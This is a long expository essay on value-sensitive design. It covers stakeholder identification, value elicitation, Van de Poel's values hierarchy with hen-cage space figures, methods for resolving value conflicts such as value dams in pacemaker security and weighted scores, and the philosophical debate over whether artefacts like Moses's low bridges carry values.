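Passers-by were an obvious group to include, but the installation also affected other people. Someone who dislikes cameras might take a longer route to avoid the plaza, and a survey in the plaza would miss them. If screens became a cheap substitute for windows, architects might design more offices without any, which would affect people who have not yet started work. Friedman and colleagues admit that in some projects a team could probably count every human being as an indirect stakeholder, and their paper on the plaza includes future generations. No team can interview everyone, so it has to choose which stakeholders to focus on.

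Their rule of thumb is to give priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. In their 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues add that designers should justify their choice with analysis or evidence, and that explaining why they left a group out can be equally important. Giving these reasons lets others criticize the choice. But the rule requires designers to estimate how strongly a system affects people before studying them, so the estimates can be wrong. For example, designers who had asked only a few men in the office with the screen might have concluded that the camera hardly mattered.

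The rule also depends only on the size of an effect. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the wrong thing to measure. They imagine that judges use software in sentencing to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. They summarise the founders' position in two claims. A person is a stakeholder if and only if they interact with the software or it affects them, and designers should value a person's perspective if and only if that person is a stakeholder.

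If the software predicts too many repeat offences, judges may send more people to prison, and the profits of a private prison's owner may rise. Ajmani and colleagues think it is absurd to conclude that he is therefore a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value, because a purely financial interest in other people's imprisonment should not earn anyone a say in the design. The rule of thumb does not exclude him, since the software may affect him very strongly.

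Ajmani and colleagues also argue that the founders' definition of a stakeholder leaves out people it should include. It seems that designers of court software should consult legislators, for example. Because the software could arguably affect human legislators, whom dissatisfied voters might remove from office, Ajmani and colleagues imagine a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have legitimately elected. It lives light-years away and is indifferent to what happens here, so no system on Earth can affect it. By the founders' definition it is not a stakeholder, although it has a legitimate right to decide whether courts may use the software.

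A defender of the founders can question the claim that every stakeholder's perspective deserves to be valued. A team can list the prison owner as a stakeholder without doing what he wants. Listing him may even protect defendants, because a team that knows he profits from false predictions can distrust his advice. The team could also listen to him and still build for fairness, as the UrbanSim team did among people who wanted different things from their city. Ajmani and colleagues recognise that the founders leave designers to decide which stakeholders matter most, but they rightly object that designers get no moral standard for deciding.

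They propose two repairs. The first, taken from research on organisations, counts people as legitimate stakeholders only if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to them. This excludes the prison owner, who is owed nothing beyond what everyone is owed. They say it also includes the alien, but they infer the obligation directly from the alien's election. Election gives a legislator authority over the software, but a further premise is needed to show that the designers therefore owe the legislator a hearing. That premise is plausible, but one could also say that a legislator belongs among the people who approve a project and need not be listed among those it affects.

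The other fix keeps the founders' definition and adds a ranking from critical race theory, a body of work on how institutions maintain racial inequality. Designers would give priority to people from marginalised groups, so the perspective of a previously convicted member of a racial minority would outweigh the prison owner's. This gives a clear answer about the prison but is less helpful in the plaza, where a cleaner who works all day in a basement office might want the screen and a student crossing the square might object to the camera.

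The test of obligation has a similar difficulty. In the plaza, the team would have to know whether filming people in a public place creates an obligation to them. Respondents who accepted all seven displays and those who rejected all seven disagreed about a very similar question. Even with a better definition of "stakeholder", designers would still have to answer the moral question it identifies.

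### Values that people do not state

Ajmani and colleagues caution that imagining what stakeholders think is no substitute for asking them. Researchers are still experimenting with how to ask. Friedman and colleagues' 2017 survey describes fourteen methods, including interviews, sketches, scenarios and prototypes, and other researchers have people talk about photographs. Researchers have recently tried to fit such methods to the way companies develop software, and to find values that people would not think to mention.

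*Guide for co-creation of ethical software* (Dullaert and Lämmerhirt, 2026) is for project managers, developers and researchers. Dullaert and Lämmerhirt, who work at the Dutch research organisation Waag Futurelab, based it on Mobifree, an EU-funded project to develop mobile software that depends as little as possible on Google and other large technology companies. The project asked civil servants, app developers, humanitarian aid providers and young adults what they found important in such software. Between them, these groups tested products including an operating system, app stores and chat apps.

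The guide has six steps: defining the scope and case, identifying stakeholders, understanding their values, analysing those values, examining the tensions between them and designing interventions. Dullaert and Lämmerhirt fit these steps into the cycle many companies already use to develop software, in which a team plans some features, builds them in a short "sprint", tests them and plans again. The team puts prototypes through "value-oriented testing" and uses the results to define values and then set requirements for the next round. The founders' three investigations are recognisable in this cycle, but a developer can follow it without knowing what the investigations are called.

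Dullaert and Lämmerhirt advise developers to look for values because a preference shows which option someone likes better, while a value explains why they care. An aid worker might prefer one chat app to another because it has a cleaner screen, or because the other app could expose the people receiving aid. Only the second reason reveals a harm to somebody who may never use the app. All four groups in the project used or developed mobile software, so in most cases they were direct stakeholders. The guide mentions risks to the beneficiaries of client organisations, but a team that learns about these people only from users relies on users to notice and report the harm.

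Mobifree also looked beyond what users say. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's information service on research projects, its draft framework combines value-sensitive design with principles from EU regulation, and the University of Amsterdam worked with Waag to connect legal norms with software design. This is sensible because users have a right to data protection even if they never mention it.

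Interviews may not reveal much about the values of people who have never thought about what they value. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, tried a role-playing game instead. Ten people aged 21 to 66 played as themselves in two groups, while a researcher led them through eight situations involving digital privacy and online fraud. In one, an elderly concierge asks for help setting up an email account and avoiding fraudulent advertisements. The players have to decide whether to spend time helping him, without knowing that he has a useful clue. They kept diaries of their decisions and reasons, could ask ChatGPT for advice, and afterwards compared the game with their own lives in a group discussion.

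Some players who described themselves as cautious took risks in the game and noticed the discrepancy only later. One knew that sharing an email address was unwise but did it under pressure from the others. Another refused to report a fraud to the police and linked this to a time when the authorities had failed to help. A questionnaire that asked "Do you value privacy?" probably wouldn't have revealed any of this.

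De Ninno and colleagues then had a language model use the material to write a profile of each player's moral outlook. To test the profiles, they had the players answer ten yes-or-no questions about new situations, such as whether to scan a code on a flyer for a discount at a café, and had the model predict the answers. With the profiles and instructions to reason like an anthropologist, the model predicted 81% correctly. A version given information about the game but no anthropological guidance got 68%, and one given only the tables of data about the players got 51%, which is about chance.

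The results suggest that context matters when interpreting what people did in a game. They do not show that games work better than interviews, because all three versions of the model used data from the same game. A simple rule, such as predicting that people will refuse anything that looks fraudulent, might have done well too. The players' questionnaire answers were also about imaginary situations. One player, a former law-enforcement officer, seemed very knowledgeable during the game but left uncertain decisions to the group. In the questionnaire, he said he would scan a code without checking where it came from. The best version of the model predicted only six of his ten answers.

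A game can also create the behaviour it is supposed to uncover. One player gave away an email address partly to see "what would happen next", which may reflect curiosity during the game more than how they treat their email at home. The diaries and the group discussion help because researchers can ask "Why?" again afterwards, this time about something the player has actually done.

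## How values become design requirements, and what is done when they conflict

People may want to keep their email addresses private and still give them away when friends press them. A design team that discovers this has learned something about what people value, but doesn't yet know what to build. In the browser cookie project, the founders of value-sensitive design turned a value into working software.

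### Informed consent in a browser

When the project began, 59% of the websites that collected personal information neither told users nor asked for their consent, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. "Support informed consent" is too vague an instruction for a programmer. Friedman and colleagues drew up five criteria that are more specific: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. Comprehension means that people correctly interpret what the browser discloses. Voluntariness means that nobody controls or coerces their decision, and competence means that they have the mental, emotional and physical capabilities to make it. Agreement means that they have the opportunity to accept or decline, and it has to be ongoing, so they must be able to withdraw later.

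The team used these criteria to identify where the browsers of 1995 to 1999 fell short. On disclosure, the browsers could alert users when a site wanted to store a cookie, but not when it wanted to use one or for what purpose. On agreement, Internet Explorer let users refuse third-party cookies, which come from companies other than the one whose site they are visiting, but only one at a time. Someone who had to refuse dozens of cookies a day hardly had a reasonable opportunity to decline.

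The sidebar the team added to Mozilla, with the information and controls behind each entry, mostly serves disclosure, comprehension and agreement. Competence and voluntariness are harder to program. A browser cannot detect whether its user is seven years old, and people whose bank's website requires cookies have little freedom to decline them.

Minimal distraction, the criterion that the team added after its trials, conflicts with disclosure. A browser that stopped to explain every cookie would disclose the most but also distract the most, so a conflict can arise even within a single value. As a compromise, the sidebar listed every cookie but left users to decide which ones were worth clicking. However, people who never look at the sidebar are no better informed than before.

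Friedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept. It showed that programmers could build such tools into a real browser, but not whether a browser maker would want to ship them.

### From animal welfare to square centimetres

In 2013, Van de Poel turned this kind of breakdown into a general tool, the values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In the cookie project, the value is informed consent, a norm is "Users should know when a site sets a cookie," and a requirement is "The sidebar lists each new cookie as it arrives."

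A team can work down the hierarchy by asking what a value demands in this particular project, which Van de Poel calls specification. It can also work up by asking of each requirement, "For the sake of what?" For example, the sidebar lists cookies so that users know about them, and users need to know about them to give informed consent. Working up is useful for existing products because it can uncover values that their designers never wrote down.

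Van de Poel distinguishes specification from conceptualisation, which means saying what a value is. Someone can conceptualise animal welfare without knowing much about any particular animal, but specifying it for a henhouse requires knowing what hens do and how much room they take up.

Van de Poel's main example is the henhouse. Engineers developed battery cages to produce eggs cheaply, so their requirements concerned things like eggs per hen and feed per egg. When animal welfare became a public concern, ethologists, who study animal behaviour, interpreted welfare as the chance to satisfy needs that hens have in natural conditions. This interpretation led to the norms that a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, a perch to rest on, and the freedom to scratch and take dust baths. Governments then turned these norms into requirements. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to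 Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018), a report of Van de Poel's lecture, gives his figures for living space as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area.

An inspector can check these figures with a tape measure, but nobody could have deduced them from the norm. An area of 450 cm² is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. European rules later required "enriched" cages, with nests, perches and 750 cm² per hen. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, allows at most nine birds per square metre of usable area, or about 1,111 cm² each, according to its *Laying hen standards comparison*. Each of the three figures is an attempt to define enough space. *Enriched cages do not meet the welfare needs of laying hens* (2026), by Compassion in World Farming, which campaigns against cages, compares the space in an enriched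 cage with the space hens need for various activities.

| Requirement or activity | Area per hen |
|---|---|
| Minimum in Van de Poel's example | 450 cm² |
| Standing | 670 cm² |
| Enriched cage | 750 cm² |
| RSPCA standard (usable area) | 1,111 cm² |
| Dust bathing | 1,190 cm² |
| Turning around | 1,316 cm² |
| Flapping the wings | 1,693 or 2,841 cm², depending on the study |

By these measurements, a hen with 450 cm² to itself could not even stand comfortably. Hens share a cage, though, so one can flap its wings if the others keep out of the way. Whether this is good enough depends on whether "enough living space" means room for each hen in turn or for all of them at once, and no measurement of hens can settle that. Animal welfare alone also doesn't explain why the requirement was not higher than 450 cm². The explanation has to include the price of eggs, which is missing from a hierarchy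 with only animal welfare at the top.

The step from value to norm is also open to dispute. The norms about nests and dust baths assume that welfare means satisfying natural needs, but it is also natural for hens to peck one another, sometimes to death, and nobody thinks a good henhouse should encourage this. If welfare instead depends on how hens feel, designers might measure their stress and could arrive at different norms. The lecture report therefore proposes a fourth level, between values and norms, for the team's chosen conception of the value. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, likewise complain that people designing for values often overlook how much the requirements depend on this choice.

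If none of the steps is a deduction, a team needs another way to tell a good specification from a bad one. Van de Poel asks whether meeting the requirements would count as respecting the value. In his hierarchy for biofuels, one norm is to avoid raising food prices, and an obvious requirement is that the fuel come from an inedible crop. Meeting that requirement may not be enough, because farmers may plant the crop on land where they used to grow food, which could still make food more expensive. Van de Poel therefore adds that the crop must not compete for agricultural land.

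Peter Kroes and Van de Poel doubt that better measurement will eventually remove the need for judgement, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's summary of their handbook chapter. Physicists can measure temperature objectively because the concept belongs to a network of well-tested theories and procedures, which lets them check different thermometers against one another. Moral values have no such network, so anyone who measures welfare by floor area has already judged that floor area is a good sign of welfare. Kroes and Van de Poel think technical codes and standards can express a reasonable consensus about which measure to use, so the choice need not be arbitrary. The henhouse figures are a reason for some caution here, since 450 cm² looks more like a negotiated compromise than a consensus about what hens need.

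An audience member at the lecture asked whether people who care about animal welfare should design battery cages at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question of what to design matters morally, but said his approach does not cover it. Designers can use the hierarchy to improve a cage once someone has decided to build one.

Van de Poel also suggested using the hierarchy to find out where people disagree. Verma, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*, do something like this for future fusion power plants. They review research that traces most opposition to energy projects to local worries about health, landscape and livelihoods, and to distrust of the people making the decisions. Developers often assume instead that residents object because they do not understand the technology. Verma and colleagues propose treating opposition as a mismatch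 in values, norms or design. Suppose a developer and a town both value safety, but the developer wants to keep releases of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, below the legal limit, while the residents want no releases at all. A leaflet about the benefits of fusion would not help, because they disagree about a norm. Verma and colleagues observe that developers seldom have to state their own values and norms, so there is often nothing to compare the residents' with. They also accept that some mismatches will remain however long people talk.

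### Conflicts in a simulated city

So far each hierarchy has had one value at the top. Most projects have several, and requirements that serve one may damage another. Hens that go outdoors can behave more naturally, for example, but are also more likely to catch avian influenza. A lighter car uses less fuel, but airbags and anti-lock brakes add weight.

Van de Poel distinguishes these conflicts between values from conflicts between people. Two engineers might disagree about whether sustainability matters for this car, how much it matters compared with safety, what sustainability is, or what level of fuel consumption would count as sustainable. These disagreements need to be handled differently. An engineer who thinks sustainability is the government's responsibility, for example, will not be persuaded by more data on fuel consumption.

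The UrbanSim team faced both kinds of conflict. It committed itself to building for fairness, accountability and democracy, and called these explicitly supported values. It treated the rest, such as affordable housing and minimal government intervention, as stakeholder values, which matter to some people but not necessarily to all.

The explicitly supported values led to technical requirements. Fairness meant, among other things, that the simulation should not favor one form of transport over another. It therefore had to represent walking, which requires a finer map than driving because the distances are shorter. To be accountable, the programmers published their source code, their plans and a list of known faults. A real traffic light in the laboratory turned red whenever a new version of the software failed a test, and a copy of the light on the web let anyone see the result.

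People also needed a reason to believe the forecasts. The team started the model with 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, ran it to 1994 and compared the predicted job density with the real one. The correlation was 0.917 (1 would be a perfect match), counting predictions that were off by one map cell as correct. Most jobs were probably in much the same places in both years, so this was an easier test than predicting where jobs would appear or disappear.

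For stakeholder values, the team provided indicators, each measuring one feature of a simulated future. Someone worried about sprawl can look at how many acres of countryside the city would build on each year. Others can look at how segregated poor households would be, or at the share of journeys by car and public transport. The software stores its results in a database, so programmers can add an indicator when somebody raises a new concern.

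This arrangement deliberately leaves the conflicts unresolved. Two residents can study the same forecast for a new motorway and still disagree about building it, one noting the lost farmland and the other the shorter commute. The team thought the simulation should inform such decisions but leave them to the democratic process. The choice of indicators still affects the debate, because people can easily overlook a concern that has no number when they are looking at charts. Acres of farmland are easy to count, but the loss of a coherent community, which Friedman and colleagues list among the public's concerns, is not.

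Some software has to settle which value takes priority when two conflict. Friedman and colleagues mention a notification service for offices in which one person's wish for privacy always overrides colleagues' wish to know what that person is doing. A strict ranking like this is simple to program and easy to explain, but it lets someone's mild dislike of being noticed outweigh a colleague's urgent need to find them.

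### Value dams and value flows

When stakeholders have to share a design, designers can use a technique called value dams and flows. They first drop the dams, which are options that more than a chosen share of stakeholders dislike. From the remaining options, they favour the flows, which are the ones many stakeholders like. They remove the dams first because an option that most people like can still be intolerable to a minority.

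*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) applied the technique to a potentially fatal conflict between keeping strangers out of a medical implant and letting doctors in. Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators correct dangerous heart rhythms, and doctors can adjust many of them by radio. In 2008, a group that included some of the same researchers showed that a stranger with cheap, home-made equipment could change the settings of one defibrillator or make it deliver a large shock. A password would block strangers, but it would also block doctors if the patient arrived unconscious at an unfamiliar hospital.

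The researchers recruited patients at a heart clinic in Boston and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. They completed 17 interviews and dropped four because of missing or irregular questions. The remaining 13 patients were aged 41 to 80, and nine had pacemakers while four had defibrillators. Eleven of them gave answers clear enough to include in the comparison.

| Security system | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
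|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bracelet engraved with a password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Password tattooed as a visible barcode | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Barcode tattoo visible only under ultraviolet light | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Wristband that blocks strangers while the patient wears it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The same wristband, with a magnet alarm and emergency calls | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The same wristband, with an extra function the patient chooses | 0 | 4 | 1 |
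| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient's body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If a single dislike is enough to exclude a system, only the device held by medical staff remains, and just three of the eleven patients liked it. Denning and colleagues therefore extended the technique to look for a set of systems that would suit different patients. They began with the device nobody disliked and added the wristband that makes emergency calls, which had the most supporters. With both included, seven patients had at least one option they liked.

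Adding the ultraviolet tattoo as the third system raised the number of patients with an option they liked to nine, because both patients who liked it liked neither of the first two systems. The other two patients liked none of the eight systems. Three patients liked the implant that detects emergencies, but opinions of it tended to match opinions of the staff's device, with a rank correlation of 0.51, so adding it instead would mostly have pleased people who already had an option.

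Three patients disliked the ultraviolet tattoo, which might have ruled it out as a universal system, but with three systems on offer they can choose another. Offering a choice solves the problem only if a person objects to having the tattoo themselves. One Jewish patient said that "a tattoo on the arm to me means a concentration camp", and someone who feels this way might object to a hospital offering tattoos to anybody.

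Offering several systems also brings back the danger that the researchers were trying to avoid. Denning and colleagues point out that emergency staff would lose time working out which system a patient had and finding the right equipment. This delay could make the option that best suited patients in interviews worse for them in an emergency. Every hospital would also have to buy the equipment and train people to use it, and manufacturers would need regulatory approval for each system.

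The technique also depends on whose opinions the team collects, and in this study the team asked only patients. *Beyond Usability* (Denning, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) later examined the needs and values of medical staff and others who would have to work with such systems. The patients were also not judging technical security, so a system they liked could still be easy to break into. Ten of the twelve who gave a clear answer were not worried that someone might change their implant's settings without permission, although seven out of nine agreed that future devices should have some protection.

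With only eleven patients, each person accounts for nine percentage points in the table, so the patients' reasons are more useful than the totals. Some disliked the wristbands because they would have to recharge them or because strangers would see that they were ill. Others distrusted an implant that any doctor could access without the patient being notified. Denning and colleagues turned these reactions into eleven criteria, such as avoiding frequent upkeep and letting patients know when the system's status changes. Most of these are still norms in Van de Poel's terms, because they leave an engineer to decide specifics such as how many days a wristband should run between charges.

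The technique leaves designers to decide how many stakeholders must object before an option counts as a dam. If one is enough, every stakeholder has a veto, and a team with many stakeholders may have nothing left to build. If the threshold is half, the ultraviolet tattoo would be accepted as the only system for everyone, even though three patients in eleven objected. Counting likes and dislikes also gives equal weight to the objections of a patient who finds a bracelet ugly and a patient who is reminded of a concentration camp.

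### Scores, thresholds, new definitions and new designs

Van de Poel's lecture slides compare four ways of dealing with two values that favour different designs. His example is NarxCare, software that gives doctors a score for a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors refused opioids to a patient called Kathryn because of her high score. The score was probably high because the software had counted medicine for her pets. If the software had explained its scores, someone might have caught the mistake. But an explanation reveals more about a patient's medical history, so explainability may conflict with privacy.

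A team that wants the best overall design can give each value a weight, score each design on each value, multiply each score by the value's weight, and add up the results for each design. Van de Poel demonstrates this method with three imaginary designs.

| Design | Privacy score (weight 3) | Explainability score (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 16 |

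Design A wins by one point. With weights of 5 and 4, which many people would consider just as reasonable, C wins by 30 to 29. Design B cannot win with any weights, because it beats A only if explainability counts for more than privacy, and beats C only if privacy counts for more than twice as much as explainability. Yet B is the only design that does tolerably well on both values. The numbers make the method look objective, but they mostly reflect someone's earlier decision about how much each value matters, which critics say needs a moral justification.

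Some researchers set the weights with the best-worst method, in which people compare the most important and least important criteria with all the others. This makes the weights more consistent, but as Verma and colleagues note, the method relies on expert opinion and may misrepresent what users care about.

One might try to avoid weights by using only rankings. Suppose that safety ranks three cars in the order A, B, C, sustainability in the order B, C, A, and affordability in the order C, A, B. Car A beats B on two values out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so the comparison goes round in a circle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. For three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest conditions at once:

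- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the separate rankings are.
- It puts one option above another if every separate ranking does.
- It compares two options without regard to where a third one stands.
- It does not let a single ranking decide everything.

In another chapter summarised by the Delft Design for Values Institute, Van de Poel argues that the theorem applies to conflicts between values in design. Weighted scores avoid the theorem because they contain more information than rankings, including how much explainability would make up for a given loss of privacy. If nobody knows that amount, or if no such amount exists, designers cannot use weighted scores to avoid the theorem.

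With minimum thresholds, the team needs no exchange rate between values. It decides how much of each value is good enough and accepts any design that reaches every threshold. If the threshold is 3 for both values in the table, only B passes, even though it could never win on points. At 2, both B and C pass and the team still has to choose between them, and at 4 no design passes. The law sometimes sets the thresholds, as it does for hens. This saves argument, but a farmer who has met the legal minimum has no further reason to give the hens more space. Another drawback is that a design that barely passes on both values counts as highly as one that does far better.

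Designers can try to resolve a conflict by redefining a value, because values may be compatible even when the requirements derived from them are not. If privacy means secrecy, the software should not collect personal data, which leaves little to explain. If privacy means informed consent, the software can use a patient's prescriptions once the patient has agreed. Explainability can be redefined too, since a doctor may need to know which prescriptions raised a score but not how the software learned to weigh them.

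A team can easily abuse this method, because it can always remove a conflict by weakening one of the values. Van de Poel warns of such "unacceptable relaxation". The criteria from the cookie project offer one check. Patients in pain who must share their records to get treatment are hardly consenting voluntarily, so in their case the new definition may have resolved the conflict by sacrificing privacy. Van de Poel's test of adequacy is whether meeting the new requirement would still count as respecting the value. This is the right test here, but the people applying it usually want the conflict to go away.

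The last possibility is to invent a design that does better on both values. The software might, for instance, show the patient its reasons before a doctor sees the score. Kathryn could then have pointed out that some of the medicine was for her pets. Solutions like this are the most satisfying because nobody has to give anything up, but they may not exist. Van de Poel also worries that they lead to technological fixes. A clever way of explaining the score might distract people from asking whether doctors should rely on it at all.

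He does not recommend any one method for every case, and the four work well together. A team could set thresholds for what it must not sacrifice, look for new designs that meet them, and use scores only to compare the designs that do. That way, an arbitrary choice of weights cannot lead the team to give up something essential.

When the conflict is between people, they can also negotiate. Van de Poel objects that powerful stakeholders tend to get more of what they want, and that future generations cannot take part. He sees more promise in what the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, where people agree on a conclusion for different reasons. For example, a campaigner and a farmer might both want perches, the campaigner because hens like to roost and the farmer because customers pay more for the eggs.

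### Scoring a conflict without settling it

Conflicts between values are hard to notice in a project with hundreds of requirements. HM-Req, a method for systems that monitor people, is meant to help find them. In it, Pfister and colleagues use Schwartz's map of values to measure how far apart stakeholders' values are.

The method starts with engineers writing each requirement in a restricted form of English, with 87 permitted verbs and a fixed sentence structure. In the factory example, the requirement is that while a worker is in a dangerous area, the system shall track the worker's location using a GPS sensor. The requirement must end with a list of the relevant stakeholders, so the engineer has to consider whom the monitoring affects. Each stakeholder then picks one of Schwartz's values and briefly explains why. A dashboard calculates a conflict score for every pair of stakeholders and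 colours the requirement a deeper red the higher the average score.

The average can hide one sharp disagreement among several mild ones, although users can open a detailed view that shows each pair. Pfister and colleagues also warn that a low score is not evidence of agreement and that a high score does not make a requirement unacceptable. They want the stakeholders to meet, revise the requirement if necessary and decide on its final form, rather than let the scores resolve conflicts automatically. This avoids the main fault of weighted scoring, because a total score does not decide the outcome.

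Pfister and colleagues tested the restricted language on 84 requirements that they had not used to develop it. It could express 66 of them fully and 15 partly. They also surveyed 17 people, mostly researchers and engineers, about the dashboard. Sixteen thought it potentially useful, and 14 thought it quite or extremely likely to make discussions between stakeholders more effective. These were first impressions from screenshots and an online version. Several participants had trouble writing requirements correctly in the restricted language.

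None of this tested what happens when a real worker and manager discuss a red entry. Pfister and colleagues mention that a firm could use tracking data to judge that someone works too slowly and dismiss them. A worker who fears this may not want to type "freedom" into a dashboard the manager can read. If they leave it out, the software would calculate a low score, and the requirement might never be discussed.

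## Whether an artefact itself can carry a value

Suppose the worker types "freedom", the manager gives way, and the engineers change the tracker so that it sounds an alarm without storing anybody's name. The firm might then advertise a tracker that respects workers. This could mean that the tracker itself carries a value, or only that the people who built it and use it behave well. The difference matters once the firm sells the tracker to another factory, whose managers took no part in the discussion, because it affects what the engineers can honestly promise them.

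### The bridges on the way to Jones Beach

Winner argues in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that artefacts can have political qualities, though he admits that the idea seems mistaken at first, because "people have politics, not things". His most famous example is a set of about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some only nine feet above the kerb. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads, parks and bridges between the 1920s and the 1970s, had them built this low, according to Winner, to keep buses off his parkways. This would make it hard for poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly depended on public transport, to reach Jones Beach. If the story is true, Moses's prejudice went on affecting people long after he had lost his power.

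By 1998 the main index of social science journals listed 151 citations of the essay or the book that reprinted it. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, compares the retellings to a game of Chinese whispers, in which Moses became an architect and the parkways became the only way to the beach. He traces the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, which relies on two interviews, one with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and one with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges decades after Moses built them. Koppelman measured one and found eleven feet of clearance at the kerb, where he had expected fourteen.

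Joerges knows of no earlier evidence of Moses's purpose, and he has a simpler explanation for the bridges' height. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries, so Moses could hardly have let buses in even if he had wanted to, and higher bridges would have cost a lot more. People could also reach the beaches by other roads. Joerges still calls Moses a "structural racist". Moses vetoed a railway branch line to Jones Beach, and in 1951 he wrote that low-income families were going to Coney Island instead because of the 80-cent fare.

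Winner's story includes claims about both why Moses built low bridges and what low bridges do. A tall bus cannot pass under a nine-foot arch, whatever the builder intended. But as long as the law keeps buses off the road, the arch doesn't stop any. Philosophers who disagree about values in artefacts disagree largely about which of these facts matter: the builder's intentions, the bridge's physical limits, or its actual effect on traffic.

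### Pitt's case for neutrality

Kroes and Verbeek collected a range of answers in *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014). One contributor, Joseph Pitt of Virginia Tech, defends the value neutrality thesis, which states that technological artefacts do not have or contain values. He argues that the bridges would not contain Moses's values even if Caro's account were entirely true. Pitt starts from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker, "Guns don't kill, people kill." He thinks the slogan offers a false choice, since people rarely kill with their bare hands, but he agrees that people are to blame.

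Pitt defines a value as somebody's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates them to act. A bridge cannot endorse anything, so by this definition it cannot carry a value. Pitt realises that the definition alone would settle the question, so he adds arguments meant to persuade people who don't share it.

He asks his opponents to take the drawing of an overpass and point to the prejudice. They might point to the number that gives the clearance, but the drawing also contains a number for the depth of the roadbed, and nothing on the paper marks one as racism and the other as engineering. On the actual road, Pitt sees only bricks, stones and pavement. (He sets this example on the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built alongside the parkways, but the argument would be the same for either.)

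Pitt thinks that even if an artefact did contain values, it would be hard to say whose they were. Some people at his university say that its football stadium embodies a value. But it may stand for prestige to the president, everything good about the university to other people, and a chance of a professional career to the players.

Pitt also argues that too many values go into any artefact for the claim to be informative. He draws on the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements when deciding whether to accept a hypothesis. For example, engineers deciding whether a cheaper way of casting concrete ceilings is safe must judge how much evidence is enough, which depends on how they weigh safety against cost. People make such decisions at every stage of designing, producing and marketing a product. If all of them involve values, calling one product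 "value-laden" does not distinguish it from any other.

Pitt's opponents therefore face a dilemma. If only people can have values, artefacts have none. If artefacts take on the values of everyone who helped to make them, all artefacts are full of values and the claim that an artefact carries values is trivial.

These arguments stem from a concern about responsibility. Pitt imagines a driver whose brakes fail when a child runs into the road. Either the driver neglected the brakes or somebody made, fitted or inspected them badly, and blaming the car would excuse that person. On this view, engineers can promise that they have tested the brakes and that the car will stop within a stated distance, and they must take responsibility if it doesn't. They should not promise a considerate car, because only people can be considerate.

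Traditional ethics is in one respect stricter than Pitt. Kroes and Verbeek observe in their introduction that if only people and their acts are open to moral judgement, calling a gun morally neutral is as confused as calling it bad. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, describes a more moderate form of neutrality taken from Peterson and Spahn, who accept that technology sometimes affects how we should judge an action. If a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, our judgement depends heavily on whether there is an atomic bomb inside, but we can make that judgement without saying that the bomb has values. A defender of neutrality could treat the bridges in the same way, accepting that their height affects how badly Moses acted while attributing the prejudice only to him.

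### Miller's reply

In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2020), Miller thinks Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can see it. Some cities divide benches with high bars that prevent homeless people from lying down. Miller points out that this works partly because few people notice what the bars are for. An open ban on sleeping there would probably have provoked more argument.

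Miller also rejects Pitt's definition of a value, arguing that a value need not motivate anyone. People can value the beauty of mathematics, for example, without feeling any urge to do mathematics. He instead defines a value as anything that is a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether an object can contain a value.

Miller then argues that observers can often identify the values in an artefact after all. Sometimes the designers have written them down, as in the design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program, where they named autonomy and gender equity. For other cases, he proposes that an artefact embodies a value if it meets three conditions: it has a function that expresses the value, it needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars on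 the benches seem to meet all three, although a city council might justify them as helping elderly people to stand up.

Miller accepts Winner's story about the bridges for the sake of argument, but his test does not support it. Joerges offers two other justifications for their height, the ban on buses and the cost of building higher. Because Miller presents his test as sufficient but not necessary, the bridges could still embody racism, but someone would have to show it another way.

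In reply to the stadium example, Miller compares artefacts to money. A piece of paper is a five-dollar bill because people generally treat it as one, and it remains one even if somebody disagrees. Similarly, a cross in a church has a religious meaning whatever an individual visitor thinks of it. The physical object also limits how people can interpret it, since a university that cared nothing for football would not have built a huge stadium.

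Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that artefacts last. People can change their minds about disabled passengers within a generation, but making the New York subway accessible would mean digging much of it up. In 2015 a single Commodore Amiga, which a student had programmed in the 1980s, still controlled the air conditioning in nineteen schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan, because a new system would have cost at least $1.5 million. Miller is right that this makes design decisions unusually important. But Pitt could agree and still attribute the indifference to the planners, who are now dead, rather than to the surviving staircase that keeps wheelchair users out.

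On responsibility, Miller replies that people can also use neutrality as an excuse. Arms dealers say they only supply tools. At Nuremberg, Albert Speer, an architect who became Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself as a technician who left politics to others. Miller cites the philosopher Eric Katz on the furnaces in the Nazi death camps, which had extra chambers to burn bodies faster and did not keep different people's ashes apart. Miller argues that it would be absurd to treat such furnaces as neutral, because engineers would then have to weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones before refusing to build them.

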